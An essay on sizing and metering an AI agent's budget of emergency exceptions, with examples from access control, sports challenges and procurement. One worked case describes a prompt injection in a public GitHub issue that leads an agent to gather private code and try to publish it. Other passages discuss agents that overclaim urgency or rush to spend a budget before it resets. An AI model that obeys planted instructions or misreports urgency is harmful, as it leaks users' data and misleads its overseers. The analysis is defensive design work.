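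Under Lido's *CircuitBreaker*, a committee can pause each contract assigned to it once, and can do so again only after a full vote restores that power. The pause initially lasts 21 days, which is enough time for two five-day votes, a four-day delay and a week of analysis. Each committee must also send a test signal at least once a year, or it loses its authority. The last GateSeal on Lido's list was due to expire on 3 December 2026.

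The hosting company could copy most of this, with an engineer re-arming the agent each morning after reading what it did. A regular drill would also help, since an emergency power that nobody has used for three years may no longer work. But because nobody triggered a seal, we can't tell from Lido's experience whether one use is enough in a real emergency. An intruder who moves from customer to customer would defeat a single cut-off within minutes. The company could prevent this by following CircuitBreaker and granting one cut-off for each customer, which would allow up to forty in a night if there were forty customers.

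### Refunds for real emergencies

If a bucket refills only with time, a justified cut-off depletes it just as a mistaken one does. If the agent stops two real intrusions on Monday, it has no exceptions left for a third on Tuesday. The owner could restore a used exception when a reviewer finds that the emergency was real and the exception was warranted. Both findings are needed because an agent can cut off the wrong customer during a real intrusion.

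With refunds, the uses in any period are at most the capacity plus the refill plus the refunds. If reviewers refund only justified uses, the mistaken uses since the account opened still cannot exceed the capacity plus the refill. But the customer loses a night's business even when the cut-off was justified. Refunds therefore suit a company that wants to limit its agent's mistakes, but not one that can afford only €60,000 of outages a month, whatever the reason for them.

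Mohammadi and Bindschaedler propose refunds on different grounds, when an agent cancels an action or someone succeeds in undoing it. Those refunds fit a budget for losses, because part of the loss never happened. They also list manipulated refunds as a possible attack. A refund for a real emergency is probably easier to obtain dishonestly, because a reviewer has to judge evidence that an outsider may have staged.

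Late refunds cause a subtler problem. Suppose the agent makes two justified cut-offs on 1 May and its bucket is full again by 13 May. On 14 May it makes two mistaken ones, and on 15 May the reviewers approve the first pair. If the meter adds two uses, the agent can make two more mistakes that day, for a total of four in two days from a bucket that holds two. The meter should instead recalculate the balance as though the justified uses had never happened. The bucket would still have been full on 14 May, so the late refund would add nothing.

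A use that nobody has reviewed should keep counting against the budget. The Norwegian hospitals could not read most of their override logs, so a rule that refunded every unreviewed use after a week would have left them with almost no cap.

### Charging by the minute

A cut-off is a single event, but many exceptions give an agent authority for a period, such as access to customers' files during an investigation. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) proposes deducting from an agent's budget for each minute it holds such authority. The proposal covers extra authority in general, most of it for everyday work.

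Its main example is a coding assistant connected to GitHub, a site where programmers keep code in repositories. With a common type of access token, the assistant can use about 40 tools, 16 of which can change things, in every repository its user can reach. To summarise the open issues in one repository, it needs two read-only tools. Asking the user to approve each extra permission may be a weak check. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of such requests.

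Under the proposal, the agent always holds a small baseline set of permissions that doesn't draw on its budget. The owner sets an envelope, the widest set of permissions the agent may borrow from. Each loan is a lease that expires automatically after a set time. In the example, a lease lasts up to 60 minutes for reading a repository and up to 20 minutes for writing to it. The agent can return a permission early to stop it drawing on the budget. A trusted issuer outside the agent grants and withdraws permissions and tracks the remaining budget.

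The ceiling forbids some actions outright, such as deleting a repository, and also some combinations. The most important forbidden combination, from Meta's "rule of two" for agents, is having untrusted input, sensitive data and a channel for changing things or sending them outside in the same session. An agent may have any two of these. Returning a permission doesn't remove it from the session's record, because what the agent has read may still be in the text it is working from. An agent that has read both a stranger's message and private code therefore cannot publish anything until the session ends.

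The charge per minute for each borrowed permission is

*s* × *h* × *w*.

Here *w* is the permission's power. The paper suggests 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. The multiplier *s* rises as the session approaches a forbidden combination. It equals 1/(1 − *φ*), where *φ* is the fraction of the combination's three properties already present, so one property gives 1.5 and two give 3. With all three, *s* would be infinite, but the issuer checks the ceiling first and never calculates it. A new property raises *s* for every borrowed permission, including those the agent already holds.

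The factor *h* makes repeated requests use more of the budget. It starts at 1. In the example, each earlier request adds 0.25, and that amount halves every thirty minutes. Refused requests also count as earlier requests. The issuer fixes *h* when it grants a permission.

Charges come out of a token bucket, which in the example holds 600 units and regains 5 a minute. The issuer grants a request only if the balance could cover the new total charge for ten minutes, and it withdraws all borrowed permissions when the balance reaches zero. Since every unit of power costs at least one unit a minute, the total exposure (power multiplied by the minutes held) over any period is at most

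starting balance + refill rate × elapsed time + top-ups approved by the owner.

Without top-ups, an agent can hold at most 600 + 5 × 60 = 900 units of exposure in an hour, equivalent to reading fifteen repositories for the whole hour. The multipliers lower the real figure, but the guarantee doesn't depend on them. As Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge, this is the budget bound of Salim and colleagues, restated for authority held over time. The bound assumes that the agent has no route around the issuer, such as a password left inside a tool. Withdrawing authority also takes a moment, during which the agent can exceed the bound slightly.

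### A build repair and a hijacked agent

In the first worked case, the user asks the agent to fix a failing build, the automated process that turns code into a working program. The agent first borrows only read access, which uses 1.5 units a minute. After six minutes it has found the fault and requests write access too, which raises the rate to 14 units a minute. Six minutes later it finishes and returns both permissions, having used 93 units. Borrowing both for twenty minutes from the start would have used 240.

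Most of that saving comes from returning the permissions early. Borrowing both at the start but returning them after twelve minutes would have used 144 units, so the early return saves 96 and reading first saves another 51. When it plans its work, the agent can see how many units each permission would use, but nobody has tested whether real agents would act on this information. Parkinson and colleagues cite a test of 11 agents in 544 scenarios, in which six of the agents chose an unnecessarily powerful tool more than 30% of the time.

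In the second case, an attacker has planted an instruction in a public issue that the agent reads, telling it to collect the user's private code and publish it. The agent requests access to one private repository a minute, and its total charge climbs from 3.5 units a minute to 49.3 by the eighth. The budget can't cover a ninth, so the issuer asks the owner whether to allow it, and adds the agent's later requests to the same question, which eventually covers 22 repositories. Ten minutes after the ninth request, the balance reaches zero and the issuer withdraws access to all eight repositories, which the agent has held for between 11 and 18 minutes each.

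Four minutes after first requesting private code, the agent tried to open a pull request (a proposed code change) in a public repository, where anyone could have read it. The issuer blocked the pull request under the ceiling because the session already contained untrusted input and private data. The budget would have allowed it, because by the paper's formulas the agent still had more than 570 of its 600 units, enough to cover the pull request at the multiplier already in force. The agent tried again after losing access to the repositories, and the ceiling blocked it again.

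The budget limited how much private code the agent could hold at once, but copying a repository may take only seconds. The simulated agent also wasted budget by holding repositories it had already had time to read. Under the same formulas, an agent that returned each repository after a minute could have read about forty before the budget stopped it. Parkinson and colleagues note that the bound limits exposure rather than harm, so actions that nobody can undo belong under the ceiling or need separate approval. The ceiling depends on correct labels, and the code could have leaked if someone had marked the public repository as private.

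All these figures are illustrative. Parkinson and colleagues chose the settings to make the mechanism easy to see, and they warn against treating the simulation as an empirical result.

### From everyday work to emergencies

The hosting company could treat its agent's ordinary limits as the baseline and each emergency exception as a lease within the envelope. These leases would draw on a separate emergency budget, which should refill far more slowly than the paper's bucket. At that bucket's refill rate of 5 units a minute, the agent in the example could keep one private repository open indefinitely by renewing the lease every hour, which uses only about 3.25 units a minute.

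Charging by the minute suits a network cut-off, because the customer loses more business the longer it lasts, but not the deletion of a database, which does all its harm at once. A lease on the permission to cut off a network has to cover the whole outage. Otherwise the agent could cut off a customer in the first minute and return the permission, and the charge would stop while the customer stayed offline. The company could reconnect the customer automatically after a set time, just as Lido's pause ends by itself, but the intruder may still be there.

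The rule that repeated requests use up more and more of the budget is harder to carry over. It slows a hijacked agent, but an honest agent also has to make a burst of requests when an intruder spreads to a new customer every few minutes. Protecting the last customers would then use the most budget. The issuer can't tell the two bursts apart by their timing. An owner who expects attacks to spread might leave this increase out, or apply it only when the agent asks repeatedly about the same customer.

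The proposal's rule for permissions that an agent keeps borrowing is easier to apply to emergency exceptions. If an agent borrows the same permission in enough of its recent tasks, the issuer proposes that the owner add it to the agent's baseline, and the owner decides whether the agent can safely hold it all the time. The hosting company could similarly count how many recent tasks used the same exception to decide when to review the agent's ordinary limits.

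## How a cap changes when an agent declares an emergency

The hosting company's agent has to decide whether cutting off a customer tonight would do more good than harm. A cap means it must also consider whether it will need the exception more later, because using one now may leave it unable to stop a worse intrusion next week. An agent that takes this into account will let some real emergencies pass early in the period, and it may use its remaining exceptions on trivial problems at the end.

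### One exception in four weeks

Suppose the agent can use one exception in four weeks and faces one incident a week. An incident's severity is the harm the exception would prevent, and it is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The agent sees the severity when the incident happens and must decide at once whether to use the exception, knowing only the odds for later weeks. For now, assume the exception itself does no harm.

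Working backwards from week 4 gives the best policy. In week 4, an unused exception is about to expire, so the agent should use it on any incident, which prevents 0.5 on average. Keeping the exception in week 3 is therefore worth 0.5, so the agent should act only on an incident above 0.5. Half of all incidents exceed 0.5, and those average 0.75. The other half of the time, the agent waits and prevents 0.5 on average in week 4. An exception still unused at the start of week 3 is therefore worth 0.625, which becomes the threshold for week 2.

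The same step works for any number of weeks. If keeping the exception is worth *t*, the agent acts with probability 1 − *t* and then prevents (1 + *t*)/2 on average. Otherwise it keeps something worth *t*. With one more week to go, the exception is worth

(1 − *t*) × (1 + *t*)/2 + *t* × *t* = (1 + *t*²)/2.

Putting 0.625 into the formula gives 0.695, the threshold for week 1. Applying the formula again gives 0.742, the harm the agent can expect to prevent over the four weeks. If it always acted on the first incident, it would prevent 0.5 on average. If it could see all four incidents in advance and pick the worst, it would prevent 0.8 on average.

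Under this policy, the agent passes over about 70% of incidents in week 1, some of them serious. For example, it ignores an incident of severity 0.65, even though there is a 27% chance that all three later incidents will be milder. The agent also has a 22% chance of reaching week 4 with its exception unused, and it will then act on any incident, even one of severity 0.05.

That last use seems to have no downside only because the example ignored the harm that the exception does. If every cut-off does the customer 0.3 of harm, acting on an incident below 0.3 does more harm than good, even in week 4, so an agent that counts this harm won't do it. An agent that ignores it will take a customer offline over a trivial incident. The table shows how this and two other changes affect the thresholds.

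| Week | One exception left | Two exceptions left | One left, incidents in only half the weeks | One left, each use costs 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.695 | 0.500 | 0.483 | 0.710 |
| 2 | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0.391 | 0.649 |
| 3 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.545 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.300 |

An agent is much more willing to act early on if it has a second exception. Expecting fewer incidents has the same effect, so an agent that overestimates how often intruders strike will save its exception for emergencies that never come.

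### Challenges in baseball and tennis

Professional baseball has tested this trade-off on people thousands of times. Since the 2026 season, Major League Baseball has let players challenge an umpire's ball or strike call, which a tracking system then checks. According to Baseball Savant's *ABS Dashboard*, each team starts with two challenges and loses one only if the umpire was right. A challenge is like an emergency exception that the owner refunds if the emergency was real, except that a challenge is decided immediately.

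Pipping-Gamón, Sissman and colleagues (2026), in *Challenge or Pass?*, worked out when a challenge is worth the risk. Let *q* be the probability that the umpire was wrong, *G* the runs a team would gain from a correction and *L* the runs it would expect to lose later by having one challenge fewer. The team should challenge if

*q* × *G* > (1 − *q*) × *L*.

They estimated *L* by working backwards through the game, much as in the four-week example. At the start of the first inning, if a correction is worth a tenth of a run, a home batter should be at least 47% sure the call was wrong before challenging it when his team has two challenges left, and at least 61% sure when it has one. Both figures fall as the game goes on because there are fewer calls left for which the team might need the challenge.

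The stakes matter even more than the timing. In one first inning, Starling Marte did not challenge a called third strike that public tracking data places outside the strike zone. Overturning it would have been worth 0.782 runs, so a challenge was justified if he was at least 10.3% sure the call was wrong. In another first inning, Nathaniel Lowe won a challenge worth 0.032 runs, a challenge that was justified only if he was at least 72.6% sure.

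Pipping-Gamón and colleagues built their policy on 1,442 games and tested it on 983 later ones. Players made 4.59 challenges a game, counting both teams, and won 54.7% of them. Under the policy, they would have made 6.14 and won 43.8%, but recovered 0.536 runs a game instead of 0.452. By this measure players were too cautious, although the difference is only about one run every twelve games. The result depends on a model of how well players see the pitch, and it is measured in runs rather than wins. It also assumes that a corrected call would not have changed the pitches that followed.

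Players seem to grow bolder as their challenges near expiry. Baseball Reference's *2026 MLB Automated Ball-Strike (ABS) Challenge Analysis* (2026) covers 4,452 challenges from the first part of the season. Teams with two challenges left won 60.2% of their first-inning challenges but only 36.3% of those in the ninth. Teams with one left won 45.7% in the ninth, which suggests that they waited for clearer mistakes. These figures don't adjust for how much each call mattered, so higher stakes may explain part of why players are bolder late in games.

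Abramitzky, Einav and colleagues (2012), in *On the Optimality of Line Call Challenges in Professional Tennis*, studied more than 2,000 challenges at 35 tournaments and found that players' decisions were close to the best strategy. Players challenged more often when the stakes were higher and when a saved challenge was worth less. Baseball players may have done worse than tennis players because they were in their first season with the system.

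Teams keep a challenge when it succeeds, which gives them much less reason to save challenges. A player who is certain has no reason to hold back, because *q* is 1 and the right-hand side of the formula is zero. If teams lost a challenge whatever the verdict, they should use one only when *q* × *G* exceeds *L*. The thresholds of 47% and 61% imply that *L* is about 0.09 runs with two challenges left and 0.16 with one. If those values stayed the same, a player would need to be 89% sure to use one of two challenges to gain a tenth of a run, and should never use the last one for that gain. Refunds for real emergencies should likewise stop an agent from ignoring a clear intrusion to save its budget, provided the refund arrives before the next intrusion. The hosting company's reviewers arrive in the morning, so the refund would come too late if an intruder struck twice in one night.

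The baseball results also show why it is risky to judge an agent by the share of its exceptions that reviewers uphold. The players had a higher success rate than the policy because they passed up doubtful calls that were worth challenging. An agent could earn an excellent record the same way, by leaving every doubtful intrusion alone.

### Spending before the deadline

Evidence of a rush before expiry comes from US government purchasing, where agencies generally lose money they haven't spent by the end of the fiscal year. Jeffrey Liebman and Neale Mahoney examined 14.6 million federal contracts from 2004 to 2009. *Use-It-or-Lose-It Budget Rules*, NBER's summary of their study, reports that agencies made 8.7% of the year's purchases by value in the last week, compared with 1.9% in a normal week.

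Some of that rush could be harmless, if agencies put off good purchases until they knew what they could afford. Liebman and Mahoney checked this using 686 large information-technology projects worth $130 billion, which the agencies' own chief information officers had rated for quality. Projects bought in the last week were two to six times more likely to have a lower rating.

The Justice Department may carry some unspent money over to the next year, but only for information technology and related projects, so its technology purchases can be compared with its other purchases. In the last week of the year, it made 3.4% of its technology purchases and 9.3% of its other purchases. Since both figures come from the same department, differences between agencies can't explain the gap, though differences between technology and other purchases might. The evidence on quality is much thinner, because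 the department bought only one of its 15 rated technology projects in the last week. That project got the highest rating of the 15.

Liebman and Mahoney also estimated that, in their model, an agency that could carry money over would get the same value from 87 cents as it now gets from a dollar. Carrying money over for only three months would bring 90% of that benefit.

Unlike an agency with a purchasing budget, which can always find something to buy, an honest agent can use an emergency exception only when something at least resembles an emergency. But its standard for an emergency could slip in the last days before a reset. The hosting company could check for this by comparing the exceptions its agent uses just before a reset with those it uses just after. A budget that refills steadily has no reset date, but any refill is lost while the budget is full, so the agent still has a weaker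 reason to use an exception.

### A quota on the word "urgent"

In the four-week example, the agent had the same goal as its owner. Suppose instead that the company trained it mainly to stop intrusions, and it gives little weight to a customer's lost business. It would then have an incentive to call every incident urgent, and nobody can check at three in the morning.

Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007) showed in *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* how a quota can make such an agent nearly honest. If a quarter of incidents are truly urgent, the owner requires the agent to label exactly 25 of the next 100 as urgent. Each false alarm it labels urgent then uses up a label it could have given to a real intrusion. As long as the agent gains more from acting on a real intrusion than on a false alarm, it does best to save its labels for real intrusions. The owner needs to know how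 often incidents are urgent, but not how strongly the agent leans towards action.

Jackson and Sonnenschein's theorem covers many kinds of decision and any number of participants with private information. It requires the decisions to be independent of each other and the owner's intended rule to be efficient, meaning that no other rule would make one participant better off on average without making another worse off. Chance will sometimes produce 22 or 28 urgent incidents instead of 25, so the quota forces a few false labels. Jackson and Sonnenschein show that the share of forced lies among *K* decisions shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√*K*. *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)* (Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel, 2022) corrected the definition of "approximately truthful", and the theorem still holds.

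Quotas can also be the best protection against an agent whose bias is unknown. In *Aligned Delegation*, Frankel (2014) studied an employer who delegates many decisions without knowing the employee's preferences and wants the rule that works best with the worst possible employee. For example, a school that doesn't know whether a teacher is too generous or too harsh can fix how many of each grade the teacher gives. Every kind of teacher in the model then gives the best grades to the best students, as the school would.

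When decisions arrive one at a time, the employee receives a list of permitted actions and crosses each one off after using it. Frankel proves that this rule is best if preferences are such that the loss from a wrong action grows with the square of the error. If the employee is only too generous or too harsh by a constant amount, a looser rule does better, such as letting the teacher give any grades that average 3.0. For an AI agent, the looser rule would resemble a budget that it can divide between many small exceptions and a few large ones. Frankel warns that such a budget works badly for an employee drawn to extremes, who might give a lot of A's and a lot of D's.

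All these employees agree with the employer that a better student deserves a better grade. An intruder who has taken over the hosting company's agent shares no such preference with the company and would willingly use every "urgent" label on healthy customers. A quota still limits how many customers the intruder can cut off, but it doesn't make the claims of urgency honest.

### When emergencies are few

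The theorem guarantees near-honesty over many decisions, but an agent may see only a few real emergencies a year. Ball and Kattwinkel (2023), in *Quota Mechanisms*, calculated that when one agent sorts *K* cases into two kinds under a quota, the expected share of wrong decisions is at most 1/(2√*K*). This limit is 5% for 100 decisions and 25% for four.

An agent under a quota can get few decisions wrong and still refuse a large share of real emergencies. If it faces four incidents a month, each with a one-in-four chance of being urgent, and has a quota of one, about 26% of months will have more than one urgent incident. Over time, even a perfectly honest agent will have to leave 32% of urgent incidents unanswered. With 100 incidents a month, the same chance of urgency and a quota of 25, that figure falls to about 7%. But having many incidents doesn't help much if few of them are urgent. If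 each of the 100 incidents has only a one-in-a-hundred chance of being urgent and the quota is one, the agent gets fewer than 1% of its decisions wrong but still has to refuse 37% of the real emergencies.

This gets worse when incidents cluster. Suppose urgent incidents still average one a month but come four at a time, because an intruder who breaks into one customer's machines usually reaches others. A quota of one a month would then block three out of every four. The theorem assumes that incidents are independent in order to rule out such months.

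The owner also has to know how often incidents are urgent. Ball and Kattwinkel show that if the quota is off by one percentage point, up to 1% of decisions will be wrong, no matter how many decisions are made. That error is small when urgent incidents are common, but if only 2% of incidents are urgent and the quota allows 1%, it can mean getting half of the emergencies wrong.

Setting a range, such as 1% to 3%, doesn't solve the problem, because an agent that wants to act more will always claim 3%. A trial period to learn the true rate also fails, because the agent can exaggerate during the trial to get a bigger quota. Ball and Kattwinkel prove that no scheme without payments can get the owner's preferred decisions across a range of possible rates, unless the agent already wanted the same decisions. Charging for each exception would work if the agent had something to lose, because it would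 then buy an exception only when it was worth the money, however often that happened. The hosting company would do better to estimate the rate from records that its agent can't influence, such as its engineers' findings about past intrusions.

Emergencies also arrive one after another, while the basic theorem assumes that the agent sees every case before labelling any. In the four-week example, having to label each case as it arrives lowers the harm prevented from 0.8 to 0.742. Jackson and Sonnenschein extend their result to decisions over time, if there are enough of them and the agent cares almost as much about later decisions as about the current one. Ball and Kattwinkel add that saving labels for later can distort the agent's claims. In one of their examples, the agent cares about the decision in only one kind of case, so it misreports the other kinds to keep its most useful labels. Most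 decisions are then wrong, no matter how patient the agent is.

### Emergency rule in Colombia

A president who can declare an emergency resembles an agent that decides for itself when to exceed its limits. For most of the four decades before 1991, Colombia's presidents governed under a state of siege, which had no fixed time limit. Since the 1991 constitution, they have used emergency rule much less of the time.

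The 90-day yearly cap doesn't apply to security emergencies, so it doesn't deserve much credit. Presidents had mostly used the state of siege against violence and unrest, and the new constitution sets a separate limit for those emergencies. They can declare a state of internal disturbance for up to 90 days and extend it twice by the same length, but the second extension needs the Senate's approval.

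The same constitution also created a Constitutional Court that reviews every emergency decree. The court can end an emergency by striking down the declaration, however many days the president has left, and this power may discourage weak declarations. Because the time limits and the court arrived together, we can't tell how much each contributed by comparing the years before and after 1991. A president who stopped at the limit while the court was still approving the decrees would be stronger evidence that the cap itself had an effect.

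The hosting company would have the same problem if it introduced a cap and morning reviews in the same week. If it started the reviews a few months earlier, it could see how often the agent declared emergencies with reviews alone, and then whether adding the cap changed that.

### Do AI agents save a budget they can see?

Athletes want to win and officials want to fund their programmes, so both have reasons to care about what they have left, but a language model may not. Parkinson and colleagues, who propose showing an agent how much of its budget each permission would use, say that the part of an agent that plans its actions has no inherent reason to conserve a budget and no fear of an audit. They suggest that the owner would have to make conserving the budget one of the agent's goals.

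The designers of the earlier budget for hospital staff had worried that people would spend whatever they had left before each period closed. Parkinson and colleagues also predict that leaving the decisions to an agent will prevent this. The procurement evidence can't confirm or refute their prediction, because it comes from officials whose programmes benefited from the money. An agent rewarded in training only for stopping intrusions would have a similar reason to use a leftover exception on a doubtful case.

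Parkinson and colleagues leave open how agents would respond to seeing how much of a budget each permission uses. They cite work in which agents adapt to a remaining budget, but an agent may not treat a stock of permissions the same way. It could ignore the amounts, or save so much of the budget that it fails to finish its task. They propose an experiment with four groups of agents. The first would see no amounts, the second would get only an instruction to prefer weaker permissions, the third would see the amounts without an enforced budget, and the fourth would see the amounts and have an enforced budget. A difference between the last two groups would show the effect of enforcement beyond that of seeing the amounts.

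That experiment would test whether agents choose weaker permissions, not when they declare an emergency. To test the timing, a researcher could give an agent one exception to use within four weeks and stage the same incident, with a severity of 0.6, in week 1 of some runs and week 3 of others. An agent following the best policy would save the exception in week 1 and use it in week 3. An agent that used it equally often in both weeks would be ignoring how much time was left, and one that used it in neither would be hoarding it.

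Until an owner has such results for its own agent, it could hide the balance from the agent. The agent would then have no balance to save and no deadline to rush for, but it would use its exceptions on whatever incidents came first. In the four-week example, this lowers the harm prevented from 0.742 to 0.5. Alternatively, the company could calculate the thresholds itself and have the meter apply them, so the agent never has to weigh tonight's incident against next week's. The meter would then need a measure of severity that doesn't come from the agent, such as the number of machines on which a separate monitor has detected the intruder.

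## How large the budget should be

The hosting company can estimate how many real emergencies it is likely to have in a month and budget enough exceptions for nearly all of them. It can also work out how much it could bear to lose if every exception were a mistake, and set a budget that keeps losses within that amount. Liu and colleagues, who ran the screensaver experiment, considered both need and possible loss when they described how a company might hand out risk points. An employee who looks after the company's reputation on social networks has to visit many risky sites, so she would get a large budget. Someone in human resources who can open the payroll database would get a very small one. The researchers offered no formula for setting either budget.

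### Enough exceptions for a bad month

Suppose the company's records show two real emergencies a month on average, and that they arrive independently of each other. The chance of exactly *k* emergencies in a month is then

*e*<sup>−2</sup> × 2<sup>*k*</sup> / *k*!

which is the Poisson distribution with a mean of 2. A budget of two would fall short in about a third of months. A budget of four falls short in 5.3%, five in 1.7% and six in 0.5%.

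How many exceptions to allow depends on what each kind of error costs. Suppose that refusing a real emergency costs the company €50,000 more than the cut-off would have. Suppose also that an exception is spare if no real emergency needs it, and that a spare exception has a one-in-ten chance of being used on a healthy customer, at a cost of €20,000. A spare exception then costs €2,000 on average (all these figures are invented). A real emergency needs the fifth exception in 5.3% of months, so allowing it saves about €2,630 a month on average. It is spare in the other 94.7%, which adds an average cost of about €1,890 a month. The fifth exception is therefore worth allowing. The sixth would save only about €830 a month and cost about €1,970, so the budget should be five.

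The same comparison gives a general rule. Choose the smallest budget whose chance of being enough is at least

cost of a refused emergency / (cost of a refused emergency + expected misuse cost of a spare exception).

Here that ratio is 50,000/52,000, or 0.96. Four exceptions are enough in 94.7% of months and five in 98.3%, so the budget should be five. Economists call this the newsvendor rule, after a seller who must decide in the morning how many papers to stock and can't sell the leftovers the next day. The problem seems to go back to 1888, when Francis Edgeworth calculated how much cash a bank should keep against random withdrawals.

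The cost estimates don't have to be precise. If a refused emergency cost €20,000, the rule would give a budget of four, and at €200,000 it would give six. Setting the budget one too low or too high also adds little to the average monthly cost of refusals and misuse, which is €7,200 with a budget of five, €7,900 with four and €8,300 with six.

The number of emergencies matters more, and it has to include the agent's mistakes, because a false alarm on the 3rd of the month may use up the exception the agent needs for a real intrusion on the 28th. If the agent makes one mistake a month on top of the two real emergencies, demand for exceptions averages three a month and exceeds a budget of five in 8.4% of months.

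The total budget also depends on whether the company sets it for each agent or for all of them together. Suppose the two emergencies a month are spread evenly over forty agents, so that each agent has one every twenty months on average. An agent with a budget of zero would fall short in 4.9% of months, just too often for the rule, so each would need a budget of one. Together the agents could then use forty exceptions a month, with a worst case of €800,000, whereas a shared budget would need only five, with a worst case of €100,000.

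### When emergencies come in clusters

All of this assumed that one emergency doesn't make another more likely, which is untrue of intrusions that spread from customer to customer. Suppose instead that each month has a two-in-three chance of a first emergency, and that each emergency has a two-in-three chance of being followed by another that month. The average is still two a month, but the monthly count now follows a geometric distribution, with more months that have no emergencies and more that have many.

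| Budget | Falls short if emergencies are independent | Falls short if they cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5.3% of months | 13.2% of months |
| 5 | 1.7% | 8.8% |
| 6 | 0.5% | 5.9% |
| 7 | 0.1% | 3.9% |
| 8 | 0.02% | 2.6% |

With the same costs as before, the rule now gives a budget of eight (seven falls just short). Keeping the old budget of five would be very costly for the company, because with clustering about three emergencies a year would be refused, up from about one every four years when emergencies were independent.

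If emergencies always come four at a time, in outbreaks that happen once every two months on average, then budgets of four, five, six and seven all fall short in the same 9% of months, when there is a second outbreak. In those months, a budget of five would save one of the second four customers. The rule again gives a budget of eight.

The company can look for clustering in its own records before it chooses a budget. If emergencies are independent, the variance of the monthly counts is about equal to their mean. In the geometric example, the variance is three times the mean, and a third of months have no emergency, compared with 14% if emergencies are independent. A few months of records aren't enough to tell whether emergencies cluster, because one outbreak can greatly change the variance.

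Some of the variation may be predictable. Salim and colleagues suggest that hospital doctors might need larger budgets in December and January, when fewer of them are at work and there are more road accidents. The hosting company could likewise set a larger budget over the holidays if its records show that fewer engineers answer the phone then.

With a token bucket, the company has to choose a refill rate and a capacity. If the bucket refills more slowly than real emergencies arrive, the agent will eventually have to refuse some of them, however large the capacity. The capacity has to be large enough to cover several emergencies that arrive close together.

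### What the owner can afford to lose

The newsvendor rule is based on averages, but a company can go bankrupt in one bad month. An intruder who takes over the agent will use every available exception, so the number of exceptions multiplied by the worst loss from each must not exceed the loss the owner can bear. If the company can survive losing €80,000 in a month and each cut-off costs at most €20,000, it can allow four a month.

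That number has to be the most the agent could use in any thirty days. An allowance of four per calendar month would be too large, because the agent could use eight around a reset. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler warn that the loss a business can tolerate doesn't translate directly into a budget of charges. Their simulation overshot its tolerance more often as the budget grew. The limit of four holds only if the meter charges each cut-off at its maximum cost.

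So the company needs five exceptions, even on the optimistic assumption that emergencies are independent, but its budget covers only four. It could go without the fifth or reduce the worst-case cost of each one. Suppose a cut-off lasts up to ten hours and costs the customer €2,000 an hour. If the meter reconnects the customer after eight hours, the worst case falls from €20,000 to €16,000, and five cut-offs fit within the €80,000.

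The shorter cut-off gives up only the last two hours, which matter only if no engineer has dealt with the intruder within eight hours. Taking misuse into account, if emergencies are independent, five exceptions with the shorter cut-off are better than four with the longer one as long as eight hours is too short in fewer than about 2% of emergencies. This threshold is low because the fifth exception is so rarely needed. If emergencies cluster as in the table, the threshold rises to about 7%. The company could compare either figure with its engineers' past response times.

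Another option is to keep most exceptions at full strength and weaken only the last ones. For example, three cut-offs of ten hours and two of five hours also add up to €80,000. A budget in euros allows this without a special rule, if the meter offers the agent a smaller action when the full one no longer fits. Chen's *Insuring Every Action* (2026) describes a similar gate for AI agents, which compares a cautious price for each action with the remaining reserve. If the action doesn't fit, the gate can replace it with a lesser one or pass the decision upwards. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026) similarly compares the remaining budget with an estimate of how bad the unlucky cases could be, rather than with the average. If a step would exceed the budget, the system rejects it and has the agent pick another.

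Exceptions can't always be made smaller. Some actions, such as deleting a database, can't be scaled down, and a five-hour cut-off that ends at three in the morning may only delay the intruder. If the company's emergencies do come in clusters, it needs eight exceptions, and dividing €80,000 among eight allows only five hours for each. It may do better to pay somebody to answer the phone at night. With four full exceptions and clustering, refused emergencies would cost the company nearly €20,000 a month on average, which would cover much of that person's pay.

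The time people have for review can set a lower limit on the budget than money does. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026), which is about AI agents that write software, treats an agent's autonomy as a privilege with three budgets: money, risk, and human attention. If an engineer needs half a day to decide whether a cut-off was justified, and she can spare two days a month, the company can review four cut-offs a month. A fifth cut-off would go unexamined, so it would not help the owner judge whether the budget is the right size.

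### Users who want a larger budget than they need

So far, the €2,000 misuse cost of a spare exception has been a fixed number. Access-control researchers who studied human staff modeled this cost as depending on what the user stands to gain and how likely he is to be caught.

Their starting point was a game between an employer and an employee who cares only about his own payoff. Salim, Reid and colleagues (2010), in *Towards a Game Theoretic Authorisation Model*, have the employee ask for access to something valuable and state what the work would be worth to the employer. If the employer refuses, it loses that value, a cost that most access-control systems leave out. If it agrees, the employee either does the work for a share of the proceeds or misuses the access. He misuses it if

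(1 − *ψ*) × *G* − *T* − *ψ* × *F*

is greater than his share from honest work. *G* is what he could gain from misuse, *T* the cost of preparing it, *F* the fine and *ψ* the probability that he has to pay it.

Suppose an employee could sell some records for €5,000, would spend €500 finding a buyer, and faces a fine of €5,000. Honest work would bring him €1,000. If the chance of a fine is 30%, misuse is worth €3,500 − €500 − €1,500 = €1,500 to him, more than honest work, so the employer should refuse. Raising only that chance to 40% reduces the value of misuse to €500, less than honest work, so the employer can safely agree. The game assumes that each side knows all these figures, including the chance of detection.

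After studying single requests, Salim and colleagues considered how large a budget should be in *Optimal budget allocation in budget-based access control* (2011), a question to which earlier schemes had paid little attention. They sought the allocation that gives the organisation the greatest expected benefit when employees are self-interested and audits cost money. A budget that is too small blocks exceptions that would have been worth making, while one that is too large leaves room for misuse that the organisation must either tolerate or pay to detect. Salim reports in his doctoral thesis, *Approaches to access control under uncertainty*, that the best budget can always be calculated numerically, given enough information about the context. In the 2010 game, that information would include the gains from misuse, the fines and the chance of detection, and an organisation will rarely know all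 of them.

The hosting figures show how much audits can change the right budget. If a self-interested employee makes the cut-offs, profits from each one and is never audited, he will use every spare exception, so each spare costs €20,000 instead of €2,000. The critical ratio then falls to 50,000/70,000, or 0.71, and the rule gives a budget of three. If audits deter him completely, spare exceptions cost nothing, and only the limit on total harm restricts the budget. Refusals and misuse would cost about €35,000 a month without audits, and about €1,000 with fully effective audits and a budget of five. The company should therefore be willing to pay up to about €34,000 a month for such audits.

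A few audits may deter nobody, though. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) models a group whose members each report their own type and receive more for a higher one. Overclaiming stays worthwhile for everyone until the number of audits exceeds

number of agents × extra payment for the highest claim over the next / penalty for a false one.

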